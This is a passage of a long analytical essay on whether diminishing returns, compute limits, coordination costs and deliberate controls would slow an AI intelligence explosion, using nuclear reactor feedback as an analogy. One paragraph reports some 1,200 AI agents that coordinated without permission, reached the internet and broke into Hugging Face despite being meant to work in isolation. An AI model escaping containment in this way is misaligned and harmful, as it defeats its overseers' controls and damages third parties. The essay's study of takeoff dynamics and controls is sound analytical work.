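The data are weak as well. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. In the second version, this assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could therefore be badly wrong. The 90 per cent figure for OpenAI suggests a ratio of research to training compute nearer nine to one than one to three. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job adverts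 and salary websites.

In their robustness checks, the low estimate stayed close to zero or below it. The high estimate fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold that matters for an explosion. That value would still allow a large burst, because a hundredfold increase in labour would raise output about sevenfold, and the ceiling on output would be over 300 times its starting level.

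### Whether small experiments are enough

The usual reply to the compute objection is that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a given model, researchers can run twice as many tests on that model. Chan and colleagues point out that this alone does not remove the bottleneck if useful tests must be close to frontier scale. The same method also improves the frontier model, and a test at that model's scale takes as many chips as before.

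A stronger reply is that researchers may not need tests at that scale. If experiments with a thousandth of the frontier's compute reliably predicted full-scale results, a company could run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-scale test. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models to larger ones. But Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed advantage raises the number of experiments only once and leaves the condition for an explosion unchanged. To keep pace with a growing AI workforce, researchers would have to keep learning more from ever smaller tests. AI might help with that, and Chan and colleagues, who call the evidence on compute mixed, add that some algorithmic progress may need no experiments at all.

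### Gains that appear only at large scale

Small experiments can mislead if an improvement mainly helps large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They replaced components of a small modern language model with older versions and measured how much more compute it needed to perform equally well. Most of the improvements they tested made less than a twofold difference. Together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, the improvements made training only 7.9 times as efficient.

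Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to the compute typical of notable models in 2023 gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage. A change in how developers balance model size against training data, which also matters more at scale, multiplies the gain by a further 3.7. Together, the two changes account for 88 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold gain that the researchers could reconstruct.

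That is a long extrapolation, because their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Gundlach and colleagues also accept that better settings might have helped the LSTM, and they did not study reinforcement learning or other advances since 2023. Still, the growing gap is a problem for the reply about small experiments, because a small test in 2017 would have made the transformer look like a modest improvement. They conclude that a limit on compute would make such advances harder to find as well as harder to use.

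Their results also cast doubt on measured rates of algorithmic progress. For example, a recent refinement called mixture-of-experts makes transformers twice as efficient at any size. Because the gain is the same at every size, a series of ever larger transformers with this refinement shows no growth in efficiency relative to ordinary transformers, yet its efficiency appears to grow by about 63 per cent a year when measured against the LSTM. Some apparent algorithmic progress may therefore come from using the same discoveries with more compute, and that part would stop if compute stopped growing.

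Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. With compute fixed at 100, capability can't pass 10,000 however good the algorithms become. But they also suggest a more hopeful explanation for the pattern that Gundlach and colleagues found. Researchers had little reason to look for algorithms that get the most from small training runs while compute was growing quickly, but AI systems working with a fixed number of chips would have a strong reason to do so. Because compute grew throughout the period, it is unclear from the record whether such algorithms exist.

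### Fixed compute spread over more tasks

A lab with plenty of compute for experiments could still run short of AI labour. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) distinguishes two ways AI can improve as a researcher. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of inference compute.

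Suppose a lab has 1,000 human researchers and enough inference compute for the equivalent of 9,000 more. Tadepalli assumes that research tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with a central elasticity of 0.61. When AI can do half the tasks, the lab's output in this model is that of about 4,200 researchers, because people must still do the other half. Output reaches 10,000 when AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks, and is still 10,000 when it can do 99 per cent, because the same compute is spread across more tasks. Beyond that, only better efficiency can raise output.

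For acceleration to sustain itself, improvements in both capability and efficiency must keep up with the rising difficulty of research. Tadepalli expresses each as a return that must exceed 1, and estimates 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. The efficiency estimate is close to 1 because research staff have grown almost as fast as efficiency, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year.

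Tadepalli also ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of the runs, a figure Tadepalli says should not be read as a probability. Efficiency was the weaker return in 80 per cent of them. Knowing how fast efficiency grows would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together would.

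The model leaves out limits on compute for experiments and for training, and adding either limit could only lower the 49 per cent figure. It also leaves out the possibility of a runaway driven by AI with better research judgement than any human, which could raise the figure.

### Chips, power and cancelled data centres

The calculations with fixed compute isolate the effect of software, but compute is still growing quickly. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with roughly sixfold growth in 2023. It found some signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Broadcom, a large supplier, doubled the computing power of its shipments of TPUs, a type of AI chip, between the second and third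 quarters of 2026.

Power supply has grown too. At the start of 2026, the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The largest power capacity at any single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

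Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* cited by Cunningham and colleagues. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. Chip sales have kept growing so far, but a project cancelled now would mostly have added capacity in later years.

Compute is therefore still growing, but more slowly than AI labour can, because AI labour grows with both the number of chips and the efficiency of the software. Suppose total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, and efficiency also grows 2.5-fold, as in Tadepalli's central estimate. If companies divide their chips between uses as they do now, AI labour grows 6.25-fold a year and experimental compute 2.5-fold. After three years there is 244 times as much AI labour and 16 times as much experimental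 compute.

The substitution formula, with AI doing all the research, then gives:

| | Research output after three years, poor substitution (q = −1) | Research output after three years, easy substitution (q = ½) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute fixed, efficiency growing | 1.9 times | 6.1 times |
| Compute and efficiency both growing | 29 times | 96 times |

If research labor is a poor substitute for compute, the supply of chips would limit how fast AI research grows but would not stop it. Because ideas get harder to find, research that grew only as fast as compute might do no more than keep progress steady.

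*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines the extreme case in which better algorithms depend only on experimental compute. This assumption rules out a software-only explosion. In this model, if the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. Under OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, AI keeps improving but reaches a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the existing trend implies. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

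Whether AI companies can earn enough to keep buying chips at this rate is a separate question.

### Discovery and deployment

A shortage of compute could also restrict only which systems companies can run, without affecting discovery. In Burtsev's model, a capability is usable only if there is enough compute for it. This limit does not directly change the reproduction number R, which determines whether small gains in AI research amplify themselves. Compute affects R only if it makes AI more useful in research or helps more of the AI's results survive into the next system.

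Burtsev supposes, for illustration, that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI and that available compute grows by about 28 per cent a year. In the weakly self-amplifying scenario, the software goes from AGI to superintelligence in about 12 years. If available compute is eight times what AGI needs when the software reaches AGI, there is always enough to run the software as it improves. If it is only twice what AGI needs, compute must grow another 50-fold to run superintelligence. That takes nearly 16 years, almost four years longer than the software takes to develop.

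At the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, that 50-fold increase would take a little over four years and cause no delay in this scenario. But in Burtsev's rapid transition, the software goes from AGI to superintelligence in less than half a year. Even at that growth rate, the necessary compute would arrive nearly four years after the software was ready.

A chip shortage that delayed a model's public release would protect the public less than it seems to. A company needs far fewer chips to use a model in its own research than to offer it to millions of customers, so the model could already be helping to build its successor while the shortage kept it off the market. Only a shortage severe enough to keep the company from using the model in its lab would slow that research.

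## Whether coordination costs rise with the number of AI researchers

A lab with enough chips to run millions of AI researchers would still have to organise their work. If the researchers duplicate work or have to wait for one another, research output grows more slowly than the number of researchers. This inefficiency could act as negative feedback on a runaway, because it gets worse as the runaway produces more researchers.

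### Sources of the cost

Researchers who don't know what the others are doing duplicate work. Suppose 100 researchers each pick one of 100 equally promising ideas at random. On average they try only 63 different ideas. With 200 researchers the number rises to 87, so doubling the workforce increases the number of ideas tried by just 37 per cent. A shared list would let the first 100 researchers cover all 100 ideas, but they would have to spend time keeping it up to date.

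Some steps also have to happen in order. Nobody can analyse an experiment before it has run, and extra researchers don't shorten a training run, which Chan and colleagues note can take three months or more.

If every researcher needs to talk to every other, the number of pairs that must communicate grows faster than the team. Ten researchers form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Someone also has to check the results and merge them into a single model or code base, where two changes that each work alone may conflict.

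### From diminishing returns to decline

Economists represent all these losses with λ, the exponent on research labour in the Jones equation, in which output is proportional to N^λ and N is the number of researchers. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls the loss the "stepping-on-toes effect". With λ = 0.5, doubling the researchers yields 1.41 times the output. Each extra researcher adds less than the last, but output still grows without limit as N increases.

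Amdahl's law, from a 1967 paper by the computer designer Gene Amdahl, does impose a ceiling. If a share s of the work can't be split up, N workers together produce

N/(1 + s(N − 1))

times as much as one worker. However large the team, this never exceeds 1/s, which is 20 when s is 0.05.

Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, adds a cost c for dealings between pairs of workers:

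N/(1 + s(N − 1) + cN(N − 1)).

Gunther's formula describes computers, whose processors may spend time keeping their copies of shared data consistent. This pairwise overhead grows roughly with N², so it eventually outweighs the work that extra processors add, and output falls once N passes √((1 − s)/c). With s = 0.05 and c = 0.0001, output peaks at about 97 workers, who together produce about 14 times as much as one.

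| Workers | Output with λ = 0.5 | Output under Amdahl's law (s = 0.05) | Output under Gunther's formula (s = 0.05, c = 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 16.8 | 14.4 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 19.6 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 20.0 | 0.95 |

In the last row, ten thousand workers produce slightly less than one worker alone. A lab with 10,000 agents can avoid this by putting 97 of them on the problem and using the rest elsewhere. *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) recommends models that predict the peak because they help operators stay below it. With sensible management, output levels off at the peak instead of declining.

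Splitting the workforce into separate teams can raise output further. By Gunther's formula, one team of 970 produces 6.8 times as much as a single worker, while ten teams of 97 together produce 144 times as much as a single worker if their problems are independent. A coordinator also reduces the number of links 100 agents need from 4,950, when each communicates with every other, to 100, when they all report to the coordinator. The coordinator can become a bottleneck, but a lab can add more layers of coordinators. The size at which a team's output peaks therefore depends partly on how the lab organises it.

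### Estimates from human research

The software engineer Frederick Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which is now called Brooks's law. Newcomers have to learn the project, and teaching them takes up other people's time. Gunther compares the pairwise term in the formula to this law, but the law is a rule of thumb about late projects and doesn't provide a value of c for research.

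Estimates of λ vary widely. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled published estimates and found an average of about 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. The estimates tended to be higher when researchers measured research effort by labour. Bloom and colleagues assumed ¾ in one version of their study of falling research productivity. For AI research, Ho and Whitfill's estimates average 1.40. Doubling research effort would raise output by 15 per cent if λ is 0.2, 68 per cent if it is ¾ and 164 per cent if it is 1.40. A value above 1 would mean that researchers make one another more productive, but growing compute may have inflated Ho and Whitfill's estimate.

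A low λ doesn't by itself make a runaway less likely. The condition for an explosion depends on λ/β, and economists estimate β from the same history after choosing λ. For the American economy, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a β of 3.1 if λ is 1 and 2.4 if λ is ¾, so the ratio is 0.32 or 0.31. As *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* explains, the return to research already combines λ and β. Subtracting a further amount from that return for the same coordination costs counts them twice.

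λ matters more for the burst that would follow a sudden jump in the workforce. A hundredfold increase in research labour, which makes progress ten times as fast with λ at 0.5, would at first make it only 2.5 times as fast with λ at 0.2 but 32 times as fast with λ at ¾.

Coordination would become an additional brake if λ fell as the workforce grew. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests this could happen because AI researchers might take on the most easily divided tasks first, leaving later recruits with work that is harder to share. Past data are not enough to determine how far λ would fall. Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation, efficiency gains at today's pace would multiply the AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much, which left time to found new fields and institutions for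 them.

### Experiments with teams of AI agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with small teams on six sets of tasks. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and four ways of organising a team. The agents either worked separately, debated as equals, reported to a coordinator, or had a coordinator but could also contact each other directly. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent.

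| Task | Change in average success compared with one agent, from the worst team design to the best |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% to +2% |
| Software repair | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

Across all the tasks and designs, the average change was −0.3 per cent. Financial analysis was easy to divide because one agent could study regulation and news, another company filings and a third the business's operations, before a coordinator combined their findings. The planning tasks were short sequences in which a single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and crafted an object. Teams split these steps among agents and used up their budget on messages.

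Teams also tended to add little when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. As models improve, single agents will pass that mark on more of today's tasks, though a research lab can move on to harder ones.

Kim and colleagues found that communication grew steeply with the number of agents, n. They fitted the total number of reasoning turns to 2.72(n + 0.5)^1.724. Doubling a team of several agents therefore roughly triples the turns, whereas a cost proportional to the number of pairs would roughly quadruple. By this formula, ten agents would take about 157 turns, compared with the 7.2 measured for one.

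In a separate test with up to nine agents, teams built on Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven and worse with more. This was the closest these experiments came to the peak in Gunther's formula. But a fixed compute budget makes a peak more likely, because each new agent leaves less compute for the others. In a runaway, more efficient software would let a lab add agents without taking compute from the existing ones. The trials were also small, using an average of 4,800 tokens, about a hundredth of what a model produces on research that takes a person a day.

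Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, measured speed instead. They gave teams of one to five agents sets of twenty programming jobs, such as writing the parts of a mathematics library. In some sets eighteen of the jobs were independent, while in others most had to be done in order. When the researchers assigned the jobs in advance, the teams sped up most on the independent jobs and hardly at all on the sequential ones, as Amdahl's law predicts. The median speed-up was 1.36-fold.

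When the agents had to divide the jobs themselves, the median speedup fell to 0.88, so the typical team was slower than one agent. Agents overwrote one another's files and started jobs before the earlier steps were ready. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Larger teams sent more messages and used more tokens without getting faster. Letting agents choose their own jobs did allow quick agents to pick up work that slow ones had left. Even so, a simple change in management produced the better result without any improvement in the models.

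Shared files cause trouble partly because AI agents think for so long. Databases often prevent conflicts by locking a record while one program changes it, which usually takes milliseconds. An agent may hold the lock for minutes while the others wait. *CoAgent* (2026) tested teams of agents that competed for the same objects. With locking, a team was only 1.04 times as fast as doing the jobs one after another. The usual alternative, which lets every agent proceed and repeats any work that conflicts, ran at 0.93 times the speed of doing the jobs in sequence and used 1.83 times as many tokens. These figures are for two standard database methods under heavy competition, so they are a poor guide to teams whose members work on separate files.

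*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) covers the widest range of team sizes, with 1 to 32 agents building web applications such as an online shop and a library catalogue. Token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents, which Wu and colleagues treat as the most efficient size. But total token use for the same application rose with every increase in team size. Token use per agent also doesn't measure how good the result was or how long it took, so it can't show where output peaks.

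Much larger groups of agents have worked together outside controlled tests. Chan and colleagues describe how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated over a makeshift message board in 2026 and, without permission, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People had assigned the agents to separate cybersecurity evaluations and intended them to work in isolation, so nobody had designed the team. The incident makes it hard to argue that AI teams stop functioning beyond a few dozen members. But the agents were carrying out a break-in rather than a research project, and without a smaller team for comparison, nobody can tell how much the extra agents added.

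### Identical copies

AI researchers have some advantages over human recruits. A lab can copy a trained model with everything it has learned, so a new agent doesn't need the years of training that a person does. The lab can also give it the project's notes and code immediately, which removes much of the delay behind Brooks's law. Agents read and write faster than people, and they can work without a break.

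However, copies don't automatically share what they learn after they start work. Each works from its own text, called its context, and must condense its findings into messages for the others. Kim and colleagues argue that this loses information and suggest that agents might one day exchange their internal numerical states directly. That could greatly reduce communication overhead, and it would make today's measurements a poor guide to later teams.

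Copies may also make the same mistakes. If three checkers each miss a tenth of errors independently, only one error in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same errors, one in ten does. The evidence suggests that real copies fall somewhere in between. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, agents built on the same model did catch some of one another's errors. Teams in which agents or a coordinator checked the work made on average 23 per cent fewer factual errors than single agents, while teams that merely pooled their answers made about 5 per cent more.

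Mixing different models, a possible remedy for shared blind spots, had little success in a small test on web research. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up entirely of the stronger model, while mixed teams of equals scored 2 points higher.

### Human review

People can become the bottleneck even if the agents coordinate perfectly. Suppose a lab has 1,000 human researchers who only review AI work, and checking a piece of work takes a tenth of the time a person would need to produce it. They can check as much work as 10,000 human researchers would produce. Any output beyond that has to wait for review.

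The ceiling rises as people check less of the work. In August 2026, AI at Anthropic completed 26 per cent of the work with only high-level supervision. If the same share of the work in the example needed no checking, the ceiling would rise to about 13,500 researchers' worth of output. If only 5 per cent of the work needed a person's attention, the ceiling would be 200,000.

Overloaded reviewers could weaken the feedback loop as well as cap its pace. Burtsev notes that human review and other bottlenecks can tighten as the volume of work rises, which would lower χ, the share of AI's help that reaches the next system. In Burtsev's transient-takeoff scenario, the reproduction number R starts at 1.5 with χ at 0.5. If a backlog of unreviewed results cut χ to 0.25, R would fall to 0.75 and small gains would stop amplifying themselves. Of all the coordination costs, this one most resembles a reactor's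 negative feedback, because faster research would weaken the loop that drives it. Nobody has measured how χ changes with the volume of work, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Whether a peak would produce a plateau

No experiment so far shows coordination costs rising steeply enough to stop AI progress. Researchers have measured the output of teams of at most nine agents, and the test with 32 agents counted only tokens. Mieczkowski and colleagues left Gunther's formula for future work, so their experiments provide no estimate of c to extend to thousands of agents. Even a good estimate for one way of organising a team might not apply to another.

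Even if team output peaked, that would limit the pace of research, not the capability that AI eventually reaches. Suppose research effort stopped growing at its maximum and β were about 1, close to the average estimate for AI research. Algorithmic efficiency would then grow linearly, with each doubling taking twice as long as the one before. If the first doubling took a month, efficiency would be about 13 times its starting level after a year and 121 times after ten years.

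The maximum output could also rise. Gunther's formula gives a team's output relative to that of one worker, so if every agent becomes twice as productive and coordination takes half as long, the team's output also doubles. A lab that had already reached the team size with the highest output could use better software to run faster or more capable agents instead of more of them. Research effort would then keep growing, except where the agents had to wait for something that hadn't sped up, such as a training run or a human reviewer.

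## Whether the limits act in time and stay in place

Diminishing returns, scarce compute and difficulty coordinating work could each slow AI research. These limits would offer little protection if they took effect too late, or if further progress removed them, as adding fuel overcame the xenon poisoning in the Hanford reactor.

### How soon each limit responds

Coordination problems slow growth first. If a lab starts ten thousand more agents in the morning, some will be overwriting one another's files by the afternoon, and results will be waiting for human review. A shortage of experimental compute appears within days or weeks, as agents think of tests faster than the chips can run them.

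Diminishing returns have no set response time because they depend on how much progress has accumulated. If β in the Jones equation is 1 and research effort stays the same, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate, whether the doubling took a year or a week. Similarly, the heat in a reactor pulse depends on the energy released so far.

These responses all seem fast enough for a development cycle of half a year, the length Burtsev assumes. A loss of funding would take longer to have an effect. Investors who lose confidence can stop paying for new data centres, but chips that a lab has already ordered will keep arriving.

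In Burtsev's model, the growth lags and the brake does not. Let ξ be a small extra gain in capability, s the current pace of progress multiplied by the rate at which research gets harder, and τ the length of the development cycle. Then

dξ/dt = −sξ(t) + sRξ(t − τ).

In Burtsev's equation, the first term is the brake, which depends on current capability, and the second is AI's help with research, which depends on capability one cycle earlier. A longer cycle only makes a burst build more slowly, but that follows from how Burtsev set up the equation. In the Vienna reactor, by contrast, the temperature lagged behind the power, so the power rose past its new level before falling back. A real lab could also have brakes that lag, such as funding.

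### How quickly a burst can build

The same equation limits how fast the extra gain can grow. If it grows at a steady rate g, so that ξ is proportional to e^(gt), the equation becomes

1 + g/s = Re^(−gτ).

The left side is greater than 1 whenever the gain is growing, so e^(gτ) must be smaller than R. Therefore

g < ln R/τ.

With R = 2 and a cycle of half a year, the bound is 0.693/0.5, or 1.39 per year, so the gain can double no faster than once every six months. Halving the cycle to three months raises the bound to 2.77 per year and cuts the minimum doubling time to three months. Raising R from 2 to 4 has the same effect.

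Growth can be far slower than this bound allows. The table keeps R at 2 and the cycle at half a year, and starts from the pace of progress in Burtsev's scenarios.

| Pace of research | Growth rate of a small gain, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Burtsev's starting pace | 0.08 | 9 years |
| 10 times as fast | 0.48 | 17 months |
| 100 times as fast | 1.13 | 7 months |
| Unlimited | 1.39 | 6 months |

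The bound covers only small departures from the path AI capability was already on. Total capability can rise faster if a lab adds people and compute.

A lab can raise the bound by shortening the cycle. Chan and colleagues describe two ways to avoid waiting for long training runs. A lab can repeatedly improve the same model after its main training, or it can use more efficient methods that reach a given capability with less training. They say it is unclear how far either can go. Even if each cycle took at least a few weeks, growth could still be very fast.

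### Overshoot when capability does not fall back

When a reactor's power overshoots, it comes back down. The pace of AI research could also fall back if a lab took on more agents than its ideas or chips could keep busy, but the capability already gained would remain. If a gain in capability were doubling every six months and the limit took effect a year late, the gain would level off at four times the size it would have reached had the limit acted on time.

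Overshoot makes more sense when capability is compared with society's defences. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute vaccines and give them to one person at a time. In computer security, the defences are software too, so they might keep pace. AI may also become superhuman in a few narrow fields long before it does so generally, which would allow more time to prepare.

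Even a high plateau could help with this kind of overshoot. If capability stopped rising for several years, defences could catch up, provided nothing irreversible had happened in the meantime. The plateau's length would depend on how easily progress could loosen the limit that caused it.

### New research approaches

A new type of model or training method could raise Burtsev's frontier, the point where research becomes impossibly hard. In the transient-takeoff scenario, R has fallen to 0.6 by the time AI crosses the superintelligence threshold at x = 0.8. If a discovery then raised the frontier from 1 to 1.5, R would jump to 2.1, about as high as its first peak. This would start a second burst that kept amplifying itself until capability reached about 1.17, beyond the old frontier.

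Several discoveries of this kind would produce a series of bursts with pauses between them. If the frontier instead moved outwards steadily, as fast as capability rose, R might never fall below 1. Burtsev's model does not predict how often such discoveries would come. After each burst, many capable AI researchers would be available to look for the next approach, but a new approach might be much harder to find than an improvement to the current one.

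### More money and better chips

Revenue could loosen the limit on compute. A company with better models earns more, buys more chips and uses them to improve its models again. Cunningham and colleagues call it self-evident that this is already happening. One version of the loop needs no better algorithms, because the extra training compute bought with the revenue is enough to raise capability.

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, when compute can grow, acceleration sustains itself only if the algorithmic loop and the revenue loops add up to more than 1. Their September figures give about 0.56 for the algorithmic loop, so the revenue loops would have to add more than about 0.44. They did not estimate the revenue loops, which involve five more elasticities, but they expect these loops to be slower than the algorithmic one. The condition also assumes that investment in chips and data rises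 in proportion to revenue.

AI could also help design better chips, and designs that suit existing factories would avoid the wait for new factories. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord describes a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which computing speed doubles every two years. Once AI researchers do the work, faster chips make the researchers faster too, so the next doubling takes one year, the next half a year, and so on, and computing speed would become infinite after four years.

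A minimum time for making each new generation of chips removes the infinity from the model. If no doubling can take less than a year, the model gives nine doublings in the first ten years, or a 512-fold increase. Without AI's help, there would be five doublings, or a 32-fold increase. With the minimum time, growth settles at a steady rate, twice the old one.

Chan and colleagues point out that companies can use better software in their research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually depends on years of manufacturing and construction. Burtsev adds that data centres need power, cooling and networks, which also take time to build. If new chip factories and power plants took three years to build, a gain that doubled every six months would grow 64-fold before they opened. The supply of chips would be practically fixed during a burst lasting a year or two, but a slower burst would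 allow time to build more, so the compute limit is firmest against the fastest runaways.

### Better coordination

Coordination overhead is probably the easiest of the three limits to loosen, since better software for managing agents needs no new factories. The gain depends on which source of overhead the software reduces. In the earlier example of Gunther's formula, where 5 per cent of the work can't be split up, a team's output peaks at 14.4 times that of one worker. Halving the communication overhead between each pair of agents raises the peak only to 15.7. Also halving the share of work that can't be split up raises it to about 26.

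Better messaging tools alone would therefore help little in this example. A lab would gain more by running separate experiments side by side, or by letting agents start the next piece of work before a long test finishes.

### Limits that research can change

These possibilities raise an objection to the whole comparison with fission. The laws of physics determine how uranium-238 captures neutrons, and a chain reaction can't change them, but AI research can change the conditions under which it takes place. In the simplest models of self-improvement, capability determines its own rate of growth.

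A reactor also changes its own conditions as it uses up fuel and absorbers. At Chernobyl, for example, the steam feedback became positive as the fuel aged. But engineers can calculate most such changes in advance, and a reactor cannot discover a better fuel.

One reply is that a limit still constrains growth after it has moved. After the discovery in the Burtsev example, R falls below 1 again at a higher capability. If a lab solves its coordination problems, it may run short of chips. This is a good argument against the view that growth will never end, but it is no reason to expect growth to stop at a safe level, because capability could pass through any number of temporary plateaus.

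How much safety a limit provides depends mainly on whether it stays in place for as long as people need to respond. If a new research approach arrives ten years after the last burst of progress, people have a decade to prepare, but if it arrives after two months, they have almost no time. Construction time is the AI limit most similar to a property of reactor fuel, because power plants still take time to build after algorithms improve.

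### Inherent feedback and deliberate control

Reactors have two kinds of protection. Hot fuel weakens the reaction without anyone having to notice a problem, while control rods work only if an operator or an automatic system moves them. In a TRIGA pulse, heat ends the burst, and the control rods then keep the reactor shut down.

Diminishing returns, scarce compute and coordination overhead are inherent feedbacks, because they slow research whether or not anyone wants them to. A rule that stops a lab at a certain level of capability is more like a control rod, because somebody has to measure the capability, decide that it is too high and make the lab comply.

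Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking, so governments would have to prepare controls in advance. They suggest considering a cap on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, and ways to pause particular AI research work in data centres.

Competition makes it hard for one company to use such controls. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that AI leaders increasingly thought a slowdown might be necessary, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the American government to support an international framework for slowing AI development.

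On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed shared, evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They want labs to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

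The Canadian education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He is right that it sets no permanent ceiling. But a limit that moves only after a successful safety test can still hold a lab back, much as Fermi withdrew his control rod one step at a time and checked the reading after each step. The proposal's value depends on whether a lab that failed the test would stop, and on whether the test measured the right thing.

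### The dispute over a yardstick

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 is like guessing among eight equally likely next tokens, so lower is better. The logarithm of perplexity is the model's loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that progress on this measure is central to understanding progress in AI, and published OpenAI's own figures. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

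Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's figures too and offering to work on shared measures. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan, each lab would promise not to cross a common limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a set milestone. The limits would use other measurements as well as loss.

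Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss describes a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, but does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. Kaplan objects that loss therefore misses much of what makes models capable, that labs could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

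That last objection also matters for the speed of the feedback loop. Pretraining is one of the slower steps in AI development. If a cap on loss led labs to improve existing models repeatedly instead of training new ones, the development cycle could get shorter, which would raise the bound ln R/τ. A limit that also covered reinforcement learning and the tools around the model would be more difficult to define, though labs could not evade it as easily.

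Technical progress can weaken deliberate limits as well as inherent ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the compute used to train AI and track chips to verify compliance. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, then after five years a lab could train a model under the same cap that would originally have needed 243 times as much compute. The agreement would therefore also ban dangerous AI research. In the paper's assessment, the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but advances in AI could weaken it.

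### What reactor designers know before start-up

Reactor designers can set their controls in advance because they know a good deal about the reaction before it starts. AI developers have much rougher estimates of how a takeoff would proceed, or none.

| Question | Reactor | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| When will growth begin to sustain itself? | Fermi calculated the layer at which k would reach 1. | A rough estimate puts the loop at 0.56 of the strength it needs. |
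| How strongly will growth weaken itself? | Engineers calculate the temperature coefficient and check it by measurement. | Estimates of the return to research have intervals as wide as 0.4 to 2.7. |
| How long does one cycle take? | About a millisecond for prompt neutrons in a typical core. | Burtsev assumes half a year. |
| At what level does damage begin? | The safety limit for the TRIGA fuel described earlier is 1,100 °C. | Developers have no agreed level. |

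The imprecision matters most near the threshold, where Ord points out that small differences can completely change how a feedback loop behaves. He also notes that measurements of AI capability are rough and noisy. Fermi could tell a k of 1.0006 from a k of 1, whereas choosing a different published estimate of algorithmic progress changes the value for the AI research loop from 0.56 to about 1.2.

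Labs could supply some of the missing numbers from their own records, but others would take new experiments.

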